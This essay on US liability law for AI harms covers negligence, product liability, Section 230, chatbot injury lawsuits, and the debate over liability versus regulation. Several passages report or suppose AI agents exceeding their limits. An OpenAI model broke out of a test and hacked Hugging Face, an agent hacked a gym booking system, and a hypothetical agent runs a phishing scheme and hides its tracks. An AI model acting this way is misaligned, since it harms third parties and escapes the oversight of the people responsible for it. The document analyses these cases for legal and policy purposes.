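# Liability for Everyday AI Harms and Its Use to Halt Frontier AI Development

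## Liability law and everyday AI harms

Liability is legal responsibility for a harm, usually enforced through a lawsuit. Harms involving artificial intelligence (AI) can include a death after a chatbot's bad medical advice or the loss of someone's savings to a caller with a cloned voice. Injured people and their families have begun to sue the companies that make AI products. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, faced about a dozen such suits by August 2026, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. Lawmakers are deciding whether to widen companies' liability, narrow it or leave it to judges. Some people see AI liability as ordinary consumer protection, while others hope or fear that it could slow the whole industry.

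Three parties recur in these disputes: the developer, which trains a model; the deployer, which builds it into a product or service; and the user. One company is often both developer and deployer. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Most of the suits so far are American, and so is the law discussed here. In the European Union, Axios notes, a product-liability directive due in December 2026 will make it easier to claim for harm from defective commercial AI software.

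### How a civil claim works

Tort law is the civil law under which injured people sue those who harmed them. Judges built most of it, case by case, and it differs from one US state to the next. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), its purposes include compensating people for wrongful injuries, deterring harmful conduct and sometimes punishing it.

Negligence, the failure to take reasonable care, is the most familiar tort. The plaintiff, the person who sues, must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the plaintiff an injury the law recognises. The civil standard of proof is the "preponderance of the evidence", meaning more likely than not.

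In a hypothetical case, a woman takes a blood thinner because an irregular heartbeat puts her at risk of a stroke. She bruises easily and dislikes the drug, so she asks a general-purpose chatbot whether she can stop. The chatbot says she can and that she does not need to consult her doctor. Three weeks later she has a stroke and can no longer work. She sues the company that developed the chatbot and runs the app. International Business Times UK's *'Don't Tell Your Doctor'* describes a real suit against OpenAI in which the parents of a Seattle woman with epilepsy make a comparable allegation, as yet unproven.

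Duty is probably the easiest element for her to prove. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that people and companies owe reasonable care to everyone whom their activities foreseeably put at risk of physical harm, even without a contract. A company that offers a chatbot to the public can foresee that users will ask about pills. Its lawyers would reply that it is not a doctor. That argument bears on how much care the company owed, since doctors must meet the standard of their profession, but it does not obviously remove the duty.

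Breach is harder to prove, because one bad answer does not show that the company was careless. The jury would weigh how foreseeable the danger was, how serious the injury could be and how burdensome a safeguard would have been. The plaintiff's lawyers would search the company's records for tests of how the chatbot answers questions about quitting a prescription. They would also check whether rival chatbots sent such users to a pharmacist. Judges generally treat a departure from industry safety practice as strong evidence of negligence, and violating a safety statute may be enough to establish breach.

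Causation has two parts. The first, but-for cause, requires that the injury would not have happened without the breach. If the woman threw her pills away before she typed the question, the claim fails, however reckless the reply. Blood thinners lower the risk of stroke without removing it, so the claim may also fail if medical experts persuade the jury that she would probably have had the stroke even on the drug. The second part, proximate cause, limits the defendant's responsibility to injuries that it could reasonably anticipate and that follow directly enough from the breach. A stroke is a highly foreseeable result of stopping a blood thinner. The company would still argue that an adult chose to trust a machine over her doctor, and in most states a jury could reduce her award by her share of the blame.

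She clearly suffered damage: hospital bills, lost wages and pain. If she had stopped for a week and come to no harm, she would have no negligence claim over the same reply. Judges are also less willing to hear negligence claims over purely financial losses, such as lost revenue.

### Product liability and strict liability

Her lawyers would probably add a product liability claim, which holds commercial sellers responsible for injuries from defective products without requiring proof of carelessness. She must show that the company was in the business of selling the product, that the product was defective when sold and that the defect caused her injury. One justification for the rule is that a business can usually bear or insure against the loss more easily than the customer can.

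CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition* reprints the standard definitions of product defects from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, such as a badly fitted bolt on one truck. A design defect exists when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and its absence leaves the product "not reasonably safe". The test for failure to warn is the same, with a reasonable warning or instruction in place of the alternative design. For the stroke victim, the alternative design might be a filter that catches questions about stopping medicines and refers the user to a pharmacist. The missing warning might be a notice on the reply itself. It is unclear whether a line at the foot of the screen saying that AI makes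 mistakes would be enough.

A chatbot may not count as a "product" in the first place. Judges long confined the term to tangible things such as cars and drugs, and treated software either as a service or as a vehicle for ideas. Some now accept that mass-marketed software can count, at least for the functions its developer controls, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026). In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's suicide, the judge let product claims proceed over faults in the app, such as missing age checks, but dismissed the parts that rested on what the chatbot expressed. The stroke victim's injury came from a sentence the chatbot wrote, so her lawyers would do better to base her claim on the missing filter than on the chatbot's words.

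Strict liability is responsibility for a harm even when the defendant took reasonable care. Product liability is often called strict liability, but van der Merwe and colleagues describe it as a mixture, with some rules close to negligence. For example, the test for a design defect depends on what the seller could reasonably have done differently. A purer form of strict liability covers abnormally dangerous activities, which are uncommon and remain highly risky despite care, such as storing explosives in a town. Frontier AI development could conceivably qualify, because few firms do it and the risks may prove unusually large. However, judges rarely add activities to this category, and they seldom apply the rule to makers of dangerous objects once those objects have left their possession. Whether lawmakers ought to choose strict liability over negligence for AI is a separate dispute.

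### What a court can order

A plaintiff who wins usually gets compensatory damages, which are meant to put her where she would have been without the injury and can include money for pain and suffering. Courts can add punitive damages to punish and deter, but only for especially bad conduct. A court could award them if, say, the company's own testers had reported that the chatbot told people to quit heart drugs and managers had released it anyway. Some state laws cap damages, and the US Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive awards must be "both reasonable and proportionate" to the harm.

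An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something. Here it might require the company to block advice on stopping prescriptions. Florida's attorney general has asked for a much broader injunction, partly on the theory that ChatGPT is a public nuisance (an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares). The Blaze, a conservative outlet, reports in *OpenAI called its chatbot an 'existential risk.'* (2026) that the injunction would bar new OpenAI models until third parties approve the safeguards.

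The law described so far is civil. In a criminal case, a prosecutor acts for the state, whether or not the victim wants a case. The prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, a far higher standard than the civil "more likely than not", so the stroke victim's own suit could succeed on evidence too weak for a criminal conviction. The prosecutor must usually also prove a guilty state of mind, such as recklessness. The penalty is a fine, which normally goes to the government, or prison, which is possible only for human defendants. The same conduct can lead to both kinds of case. CALI's *A 21st-Century Overview of Tort Law*, an open casebook, gives the example of a driver who causes serious harm and may face a criminal charge as well as a negligence suit.

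### The default rule and its exceptions

Tort law covers AI developers by default, as it covers other businesses, without any statute about AI. Legislatures sometimes change that default, as Congress did for civilian nuclear power in 1957 when it passed the Price-Anderson Act, which set up a special scheme of liability and compulsory insurance. State lawmakers introduced around 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 became law, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026).

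An older federal statute that doesn't mention AI can also displace state law. Patients have sued insurers that allegedly let an unreliable AI model decide whether to pay for their care after a hospital stay. Two federal trial judges found that the Medicare statute blocked the patients' claims under state consumer-protection law but not others, such as breach of contract.

The best-known exception for technology companies is Section 230, part of a 1996 federal law. It bars anyone from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. For example, if one person defames another on Facebook, the victim can sue the author but not Meta (Reason, *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*, 2026). The protection remains strong for hosted material. On 23 November 2026, New York's highest court relied on it to dismiss claims against social media companies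 over a racist mass shooting in Buffalo, by four votes to three (HeadTopics, *New York Court Upholds Section 230 Immunity for Social Media Firms*).

Section 230 has limits that matter for AI. It does not protect companies against federal criminal law or intellectual property claims, or cover material they helped to make. The statute, published in the U.S. Code as *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. Many judges ask whether the company materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates this test with Roommates.com. The site was protected for an open text box in which people described the flatmate they wanted, even if some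 descriptions were discriminatory, but not for its search tools, which sorted listings by sex, sexual orientation and the presence of children.

People disagree about whether a chatbot's reply is more like the text box or the search tools. Those who favour protection say that the output, like autocomplete, depends entirely on the user's prompt and other people's data. Two trial courts have protected search engines' autocomplete suggestions. Opponents point out that a language model composes sentences nobody else wrote. Their argument looks stronger for the blood-thinner reply, but it would be weaker if the chatbot had merely fetched a stranger's forum post urging people to quit the drug. The civil-liberties group EFF (2026) draws the line in roughly the same place, with protection for tools that only aggregate existing material and none for companies that materially contribute to harmful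 content.

Courts have not settled whether Section 230 protects AI-generated output. In August 2026, Crowell & Moring's law firm alert *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) still described this defense as a question of first impression. Both sides have had reasons to avoid the question. Plaintiffs frame their claims around design, and OpenAI won a defamation case, *Walters v. OpenAI*, on ordinary defamation law without raising Section 230, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability*. Even if Section 230 did not apply, the stroke victim would still have to prove every element of her claim.

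### Everyday and catastrophic harm

An everyday harm is an injury that courts can identify and compensate. Writers on AI often call such harms "mundane", though they can be serious. Examples are the stroke and the loss of a pensioner's savings to a caller who used AI to copy a grandson's voice. Catastrophic harms, up to and including human extinction, are too large for any company or insurer to compensate. Examples would be a pandemic from a pathogen that someone built with a model's expert help, or an AI system that escapes its developer's control and cannot be shut down. The difference matters because, as van der Merwe and colleagues observe, the threat of damages beyond everything a company owns gives it no further financial reason to take care.

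California's 2025 law on frontier AI draws a different line between everyday and catastrophic harm. The law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model's evasion of control. The largest AI companies could pay a billion dollars, so some incidents that are catastrophic under the statute would still be compensable. If a chatbot gave the same bad advice about blood thinners to thousands of people and 60 of them died, the deaths would fall outside the statutory definition, and each family could sue.

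Cyberattacks can be everyday harms or catastrophic ones. In a 2026 Australian case, a user asked an AI agent (a system that acts on its own through websites and accounts) for a place in a full gym class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a much larger hypothetical case, in which researchers ask a model to write a computer worm that escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. Each owner has a repair bill, so in one sense the worm causes millions of everyday harms. But the total might exceed the AI company's assets, and the damage from a worm that shut down hospitals and payment systems across a country probably would. The company could be equally careless in all of these cases. Victims of cybercrime may also struggle to prove a claim, since they may never learn that an AI system was involved.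 Some other harms, such as interference in an election, fit neither class well, because no particular person has an injury for which a court can set damages.

### Two separate questions

Whether developers should pay for everyday AI harms is a separate question from whether making them pay would stop frontier development. The first is about fairness and incentives, in this case who should bear the cost of the stroke. The second is a prediction, and it depends on things the stroke victim's case cannot settle, such as how many claims succeed, how large the awards are relative to the industry's revenue, and whether judges order companies to stop as well as pay.

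Reasonable people can hold any combination of views on whether developers should be liable for everyday AI harms and whether liability would halt frontier development. Someone may think that developers should pay and that they will keep building AI anyway, as carmakers have kept making cars through a century of lawsuits. Someone else may agree that developers should pay and expect the bills to close the labs. A third person may oppose liability because they expect it to close the labs. A fourth may think that users or deployers should pay, and that the sums would be too small to slow anyone down.

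People who expect lawsuits to end frontier AI development may still disagree about whether to support those lawsuits, because they disagree about whether development should stop. An investor who expects this outcome will want legal protection from the suits, while a campaigner for a halt will want more of them.

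## Whether existing law is enough for everyday harms

The woman who had a stroke after a chatbot told her to stop taking her blood thinner could sue under rules that judges developed long before chatbots existed. Some investors, academics and politicians think this is good enough, and that lawmakers should leave everyday AI harms to courts and prosecutors. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

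1. General law already covers AI. Anyone who causes harm with a new tool answers for it under the same rules as before.
2. Judges have adapted those rules to earlier technologies and can adapt them to this one.
3. Lawsuits and prosecutions respond to injuries that have happened, while rules on how companies develop AI rest on guesses about injuries that might.
4. Lawmakers therefore have no reason to create a new regime until someone shows a gap in the existing one.

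People on both sides of the debate often confuse three claims. The first is that existing law applies to AI, so victims can sue. The second is that existing law is adequate, meaning that victims with good claims usually recover their losses and that companies take enough care because they expect to pay. The third and most ambitious is that liability should replace regulation, such as a requirement that a government agency approve a model before release. The stroke victim's right to sue shows that existing law applies, but not that she could prove her case or that the prospect of her suit gave the company enough reason to build a filter. Even if she won, the verdict would come after a stroke that testing before release might have prevented.

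### Who makes the argument

An early version of the debate took place at a U.S. Senate hearing on 16 May 2023. According to the transcript, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, the Republican senator Josh Hawley doubted that a new AI agency would work, because companies usually end up controlling the agencies that regulate them. "Why don't we just let people sue you?" he asked. He proposed a federal right to sue for anyone harmed by generative AI, including through class actions.

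Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, answered, "Can't people sue us?" He thought victims could already sue OpenAI under many existing laws, and added that clearer rules for the technology would be good. His answer claimed little more than that existing law applies. Earlier in the hearing, he had asked Congress for a new agency that would license the most capable models and could withdraw their licences. Such suits would target his company, though he testified that he held no equity in it.

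Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who also testified, objected that Hawley's plan would enrich lawyers and work too slowly, since litigation could take a decade or more. Marcus also saw gaps in the law, for instance when someone produces billions of pieces of misinformation, none of which does much damage alone. Hawley asked whether the courts would be slower than Congress, and Marcus said that in some ways they would. More than three years later, Congress has passed no general law on AI liability or licensing.

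The fullest statement of the argument is *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI*, by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which calls regulating development a "bank shot" and regulating harm a direct one. For example, lawmakers can prohibit fraud and prosecute the people who commit it, or they can make everyone who builds a tool assess whether a fraudster might someday use it. The firm thinks that prosecution is far more likely to reduce fraud, and that the assessments would fall hardest on start-ups, which have less money and time for paperwork than their large rivals. Andreessen Horowitz invests in such start-ups, but says it would also lose money if unsafe products provoked a public backlash, because its funds last 10 to 20 years.

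However, the firm wants existing law changed. It asks lawmakers to consider caps on damages, a time limit on lawsuits that starts at a product's release, and a rule that each defendant pays only for its own share of the fault. It also wants courts to presume that users are responsible for what they prompt a model to produce. Most of these changes would leave some victims with less than they could claim today. The firm says it worries that plaintiffs will win the pending cases against developers of general-purpose tools, and that the resulting liability will suppress AI development. So it considers existing law strong enough to make regulation unnecessary, but too strong in some of the cases plaintiffs are bringing.

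Maarten Herbosch (2025) takes a more modest position in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*. Herbosch is a law professor at KU Leuven in Belgium and a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, and has no obvious financial stake. He thinks today's AI agents resemble ordinary products more than critics assume, and that negligence and product liability can deal with the harm they do "with targeted adjustments", although some of those adjustments are large.

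Two American think-tank publications come closer to saying outright that existing law is enough. The International Center for Law & Economics argues in *AI Regulation and the Case for a Federal Moratorium* that most supposed AI harms so far are familiar legal problems in a new form. Daniel Lyons (2025) warns in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* that heavier penalties for AI use would deter people from adopting it and favour rich organisations over start-ups and nonprofits.

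### Whether general law covers AI

Existing law is enough for most everyday harms. At the 2023 hearing, Christina Montgomery of IBM pointed out that a company that discriminates in lending or hiring while relying on an AI tool is responsible, just as if an employee had made the decision. By the autumn of 2026, people who agree on little else accepted the general point. A New York Times article, reprinted in The Indian Express as *AI is going rogue. Who should be held responsible?*, reported that three of them had said AI companies are liable: Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia; David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump; and Lina Khan, a regulator under President Biden who thinks prosecutors can already charge the companies.

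AI agents make it less certain that existing law is enough. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, another technology company. Legal experts told the Times that a court could well find the developer liable in such a case, because it ran the test itself and may have known what its model could do. They were less sure about open-source models, which others can alter, and about new kinds of harmful behaviour, since negligence depends on foreseeable harm. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, warned of "victims without perpetrators".

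Gabriel Weil's *The Case for AI Liability* (2025) describes a harm that existing law might leave uncompensated. A user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides the easiest way is to send phishing emails and steal strangers' identities, and it covers its tracks so well that a careful user would notice nothing. The victims therefore cannot show that the user was negligent. To win against the developer, they would have to name a specific precaution that it should have taken and that would have prevented the theft, and there may not be one. If there isn't, nobody is liable for conduct that would be a tort if a person did it.

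Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, to close this gap. The bill would make the developer liable to a victim who is not a user of the system if the victim proved that the agent's conduct would be a tort had a human engaged in it, and that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. Some torts require a particular state of mind, so the bill would let a judge or jury draw the same inference about the agent's state of mind as they would about a person who behaved the same way. The developer could try to rebut that inference.

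Martin Hilbert, a communication professor at the University of California, Davis, thinks existing principles go further than this. In a journal paper summarised in The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI*, he traces responsibility through the human choices behind a system: its objective, its training, how a company deploys and monitors it, and what the user asks for. On this view, a developer can be responsible for an output it did not predict if the failure was of a known kind. That seems right, and it suggests that Weil's gap will shrink for each type of misbehaviour as incidents accumulate. After the Hugging Face incident, a developer can hardly claim that hacking by its agents was unforeseeable. But the first victims of a new type of misbehaviour would still have trouble, and proving foreseeability does not establish which precaution would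 have worked.

### What courts did with earlier technologies

Judges have adapted liability law to new technology before. In 1916, for example, New York's highest court let a driver sue Buick over a defective wheel, although he had bought the car from a dealer and had no contract with Buick. Congress did not pass a general car-safety law until 1966, but it still found one necessary after fifty years of lawsuits. Lawmakers also stepped in for other technologies that defenders of existing law often cite. Congress created a special liability scheme for nuclear power, and early aviation laws held operators strictly liable.

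*Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces a post by Karen Kornbluh, a former US technology official, that lists cars, planes, drugs and financial services as industries where government standards, compliance checks, incident reporting and investigation, and liability exist together. Her list does not show how much each part contributed to safety, and it covers only mature industries. An opponent could say that AI is closer to the car industry of 1916, and that Congress should learn from some lawsuits before it writes standards.

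Even where judges can adapt the rules, the process may leave early victims badly placed. One difficulty is setting the standard of care. In AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), Kevin Frazier, a law and AI fellow at the University of Texas, agrees that tort law has adapted well in the past. But he thinks it is too early to make it the main tool for AI, because safety practices are still changing and there is no consensus on what counts as a reasonable precaution or who should decide. Judges without technical training could steer the industry by accident. State lawmakers could do the same with phrases such as "unreasonable risk", and Frazier wants Congress to prevent fifty different state regimes.

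Weil's article replies to Frazier and draws the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. Weil argues that regulators who write rules in advance need some agreement about how dangerous AI is, which experts are far from reaching, while liability can work without it because companies pay according to the injuries that actually occur. A company that thinks its model is safe can back that judgement with its own money. Weil also thinks Frazier exaggerates the problem of fifty regimes, since the basic elements of negligence are much the same in every state. This is only partly convincing, because states differ in their caps on damages and in how they treat a victim's own fault, so the same injury can cost a company very different sums.

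Weil shares some of Frazier's doubts about negligence, though. When an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people or whether a lighter car would have done. Weil expects courts to treat AI developers the same way. They will ask whether a company used the usual safety techniques, but probably not whether it should have released a model with those abilities at all, given how little anyone knew about controlling it. Weil therefore proposes strict liability, which would make developers liable even if they had taken reasonable care.

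Proving causation is a second difficulty, and Herbosch concedes it more fully than most defenders of existing law. The victim often cannot tell whether an injury came from careless development or from the unavoidable errors of a good system, and the company holds the evidence. The European Union considered a rule that would have helped, under which courts would presume that the fault caused the harm once a victim had proved both, but did not adopt it.

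Herbosch suggests borrowing the "loss of chance" rule from medical malpractice, under which a court awards the total harm multiplied by the probability that the defendant caused it. Suppose the stroke victim's losses are $2 million, and the medical evidence gives a 40% probability that she would have avoided the stroke if she had stayed on her pills. She would receive $800,000 under loss of chance, but nothing under the ordinary standard of "more likely than not". If 100 people were in her position, the chatbot would have caused about 40 of the strokes and $80 million of harm, and the company would pay nothing under the ordinary rule. If the probability were 60%, the same rule would make the company pay $200 million for $120 million of harm.

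Herbosch's other main adjustment is for courts to treat a fault that comes from bad training data as a manufacturing defect, for which the company pays however careful it was. Courts would normally treat it as a design defect, so the victim has to show that the company could reasonably have done better. Without this change, he writes, product liability fails to give developers enough incentive to make AI safe. So one of the more careful defenders of existing law thinks it is inadequate as it stands. Judges could make both changes without a statute, which supports the premise that courts can adapt. It is unclear whether they will, and people injured in the meantime have to sue under the current rules.

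### Suing after a harm or regulating before it

The premise that lawsuits deal with real injuries and development rules with guesses is partly true. A jury in the stroke case would know what the chatbot wrote and what happened to the woman who read it, while an official writing an impact-assessment rule knows neither. Frazier worries that companies would respond to such a rule with "accountability theatre", paperwork that makes nobody safer. Weil adds that a company has little reason to exceed a fixed standard, whereas the threat of damages continues for as long as the product is on sale.

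But the contrast is less sharp than Andreessen Horowitz makes it. A design-defect suit is also about how a company developed its product. The jury decides whether the company should have built the filter, and other developers take note. The fraud example works because the fraudster is a separate person whom a prosecutor can charge. In the blood thinner example there is no such person, so the company's development choices are the only conduct to examine. Such suits compensate victims, but they protect few other people unless companies expect, before anyone is hurt, that they will have to pay.

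One weakness of relying on lawsuits is that they are slow, as Marcus told the senators, and a model can reach a very large number of people before a case is decided. Hawley replied in 2023 that companies respond to the threat of a suit long before a verdict, and he asked how IBM would like to face one for $100 billion. That is plausible for a company that expects to exist, and to employ the same executives, when the verdict arrives, but less so for a start-up whose founders hope to sell it within two years.

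Another weakness is that many losses are too small to sue over. Suppose a flaw in an AI shopping agent will overcharge a million customers by $10 each, and a fix would cost $2 million. The fix is worth making because it would prevent $10 million of losses. But few people sue over $10, and even if one customer in ten recovered the money, the company would pay only $1 million, half the cost of the fix. Class actions are the usual remedy, and Hawley's 2023 proposal included them. However, many consumer contracts require customers to bring disputes one at a time before a private arbitrator, and American courts generally enforce these clauses. Companies also have too little incentive to prevent larger losses if victims do not know that an AI system was involved or cannot prove it.

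Public enforcers can fill some of the gap, because an attorney general can sue over a million small losses at once. But Frazier doubts that state attorneys general have enough money or expertise to do this. a16z admits that liability rules become "paper tigers" without the capacity to enforce them, so the firm asks for better-funded enforcers. It also suggests letting attorneys general and federal agencies, instead of private plaintiffs, bring cases over AI development, which would make victims more dependent on the offices whose capacity Frazier doubts. The shortage of expertise is not an argument for regulation, though, because regulators need expertise too. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a former state attorney general who chaired the 2023 hearing, warned that AI companies would "run circles around" any number of new agencies that lacked scientific staff.

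These problems also affect the last step of the argument, that lawmakers should wait until someone shows a gap. Normally the evidence would be deserving victims who sued and lost. But people who lose $10, or who can't trace their injury to a model, mostly never sue, so there may be no such record even if the gap is large. ICLE fairly objects that critics infer the need for new rules from the mere possibility of new harms, and Weil's phishing agent is hypothetical. Still, agents have now hacked real companies, and the causation problems Herbosch describes come from the doctrine itself, so lawmakers can see them without waiting for lawsuits to fail.

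Existing law looks reasonably adequate for everyday harms when the injury is serious, the victim knows which product caused it, and some person made an identifiable mistake. It looks inadequate when the loss is small, the cause is uncertain, or an AI agent did something no careful person would have foreseen. Most of the proposed remedies for these cases would change liability law and do not require an agency that approves models.

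### Liability instead of regulation

The claim that liability should replace regulation became a public dispute in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in frontier AI development, and Altman and Elon Musk backed the idea. Sacks replied on X on 13 September, telling the companies to "go ahead", according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Debate*. He argued that if their unreleased models were so dangerous, they could slow down by themselves, and should not ask for a waiver of antitrust law or for government approval of models in return. "Stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability," he wrote. Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability* also quotes this line.

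Sacks argued that the companies already had enough incentive to be careful because they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if a model enabled a truly damaging cyberattack, and because customers avoid models that behave unpredictably. He made a similar point in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, saying, "If you can't control it, then don't do it." Sacks did not want development to stop, and warned that China would race ahead if America paused. He co-founded the investment firm Craft Ventures and has invested in SpaceX, which Musk heads.

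Joe Lonsdale, another investor, made a similar case in an interview that Sacks shared a few days later. As Marcus describes it, Lonsdale wanted AI companies to pay for the damage they cause and attacked regulation. Lonsdale co-founded Palantir, founded the venture firm 8VC and owns a small stake in Anthropic, so he could lose a little from suits against Anthropic and gain from lighter rules for the companies his firm backs. He told a Reuters event that he did not want "an oligopoly that controls all of our policy" (CNA, *Anthropic investor Lonsdale says AI firms stoking fear to sway policy*). His suspicion is reasonable, since a licensing system can protect large companies from small rivals, as Marcus himself told the Senate in 2023. That is a reason to be careful about who writes the rules, but it doesn't support the idea that lawsuits could do the same job.

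When Sacks says "supersedes," he assumes that a regulator's approval would displace liability, but that depends on what Congress writes. Patients can generally sue the maker of a brand-name drug over inadequate warnings even though federal regulators approved the label. For medical devices that go through the strictest review, a federal statute blocks most such suits. Congress could choose either model for AI. If the labs sought approval as a shield from lawsuits, Sacks would have a good objection to that part of their proposal, and lawmakers could answer it with one sentence preserving victims' claims.

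Sacks's point about customers has a limit that Weil had identified a year earlier. Users who suffer from a bad product can switch to another, but third parties have no such leverage because they were never customers. Hugging Face did not choose to have OpenAI's model inside its systems. OpenAI's business customers may well dislike the news and ask for more reliable models, as Sacks predicts, but they have no particular reason to demand as much safety as third parties would. Third parties therefore depend almost entirely on liability for protection. Weil thinks liability is well suited to protecting them, but current negligence rules may leave victims with nothing, as in the phishing example.

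Marcus answered Sacks and Lonsdale on 17 September. He agreed that companies should be liable but said that regulation is still necessary, since aviation needs and has both. He thinks Sacks may want to protect his own AI investments. Marcus has a different stake, since he wrote a book on taming Silicon Valley and has long advocated regulation. He overstates his case when he calls liability "pointless" without the right regulation. The stroke victim can sue without such regulation, and makers of cars, tobacco and opioids have changed their products or sales practices under pressure from lawsuits.

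A better reason to want both liability and regulation is that each can make up for some of the other's weaknesses. Breaching a safety statute can count as negligence, so official standards would settle some of the uncertainty that troubles Frazier. Mandatory incident reports would give plaintiffs evidence that companies now hold. Liability gives companies a reason to do more than the rules require. These benefits weaken the claim that a country must choose between the two, though they don't prove that any particular regulation is worth its cost, which start-ups would feel most. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) compares Sacks's preference to Europe's, because the EU's new product-liability rules treat standalone software as a product under strict liability. But the EU has also passed an AI Act that regulates systems by their level of risk,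 so Europe is a poor example of liability in place of regulation.

Hawley, who began the argument in 2023, is now asking for new law. On 30 September 2026 he told a Senate hearing that AI agents are "a product" and that people who make them recklessly should pay for the damage, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. His planned bill would make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence, so for many victims the bill would add little to the suits state law already allows. If Congress let the bill displace those suits, some victims would be worse off.

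Many supporters of AI lawsuits regard them as a stopgap. The New York Times editorial board, in a piece reprinted as DT Next's *Product liability*, calls liability "an incomplete answer" and wants a federal commission to license new models, but expects no such law soon and so urges victims to sue now. The newspaper is itself suing OpenAI over copyright. Van der Merwe and colleagues take a similar position in their Lawfare article on tort law, and say they would probably choose regulation over liability if forced to pick one. Ketan Ramakrishnan, who co-wrote that article, argues elsewhere that judge-made tort law will largely govern frontier AI until serious regulation arrives, and gives a qualified defence of using negligence to govern it. Sacks and the Times board therefore agree that companies should answer in court this year for the harm their models do, but disagree about whether Congress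 should add anything to that.

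## What the chatbot injury lawsuits show about existing law

By December 2026, families had been suing chatbot companies for just over two years, long enough for a first test of the claim that courts can deal with AI harms as they arise. The suits had led to a few rulings that let cases continue, one group of settlements and some product changes. No jury was known to have decided whether a chatbot company was responsible for a death or injury.

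Most of what the public knows about these cases comes from complaints, which give the plaintiffs' version of events. A company usually answers with a motion to dismiss. The judge then assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks only whether they would amount to a valid claim. If the judge denies the motion, the plaintiff can gather evidence and move towards a trial, but no judge or jury has yet found that the chatbot did what the complaint describes.

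### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued in federal court in Florida in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had been talking to a bot based on *Game of Thrones* on Character.AI, an app where chatbots play characters. Garcia alleged that these conversations caused his mental decline and his death. She sued the app's developer, its two founders and Google, which had employed both founders before they started the company and later rehired them.

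In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She allowed the product claims because they concerned the app's features, not only the bot's words. Character argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the suit. Conway said she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", according to AM 590 The Answer's *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*.

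The claim against Google shows how little a ruling on a motion to dismiss proves. Garcia alleged that Google had decided in 2021 not to launch the founders' model, and that its employees had worried that users would read too much meaning into the text. Conway thought this could support an inference that Google knew Character was distributing a defective product. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that she could not consider evidence of what Google had done to correct the problem since 2021. The same limit applies to motions to dismiss in any lawsuit, but some news reports treated the ruling as a verdict on the companies' conduct.

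In July 2025 Conway refused to let the defendants appeal early, and the two sides settled before a higher court could review the ruling. A 7 January 2026 filing covered Garcia's case, and the defendants also settled four others in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to court documents reported by ABC 17 News. The terms were not public. The judge dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case (JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) calls it a landmark). Character has since gone bankrupt. The case took seven months to reach its main ruling and fifteen to settle. It ended without a finding on whether the app was defective or had caused Setzer's death.

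### Raine and the other California cases

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT validated his most self-destructive thoughts and gave him information about methods. In their complaint, they argue that OpenAI owed reasonable care to "all foreseeable users", including vulnerable ones such as minors.

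OpenAI denies responsibility and blames Adam's "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of the product. It says that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he tried to get around its safeguards, as Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports. A jury could see the referrals as evidence that OpenAI had built a real safeguard, or as evidence that the system detected the danger each time and carried on talking. The Raines' lawyers will ask why it did not end the conversation or alert someone.

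The Raines' case is now one of twelve ChatGPT suits from several California counties that a judge agreed on 3 February 2026 to coordinate under one trial judge. The order, San Francisco County Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), records that OpenAI supported the request and the Raines opposed it. It froze every case until a trial judge was appointed and barred new challenges to the complaints in the meantime. Coordination spares the parties twelve separate disputes over the same documents, but it also delayed any ruling on whether the Raines have a valid claim. Published reports up to early December 2026 mention no such ruling, trial date or verdict.

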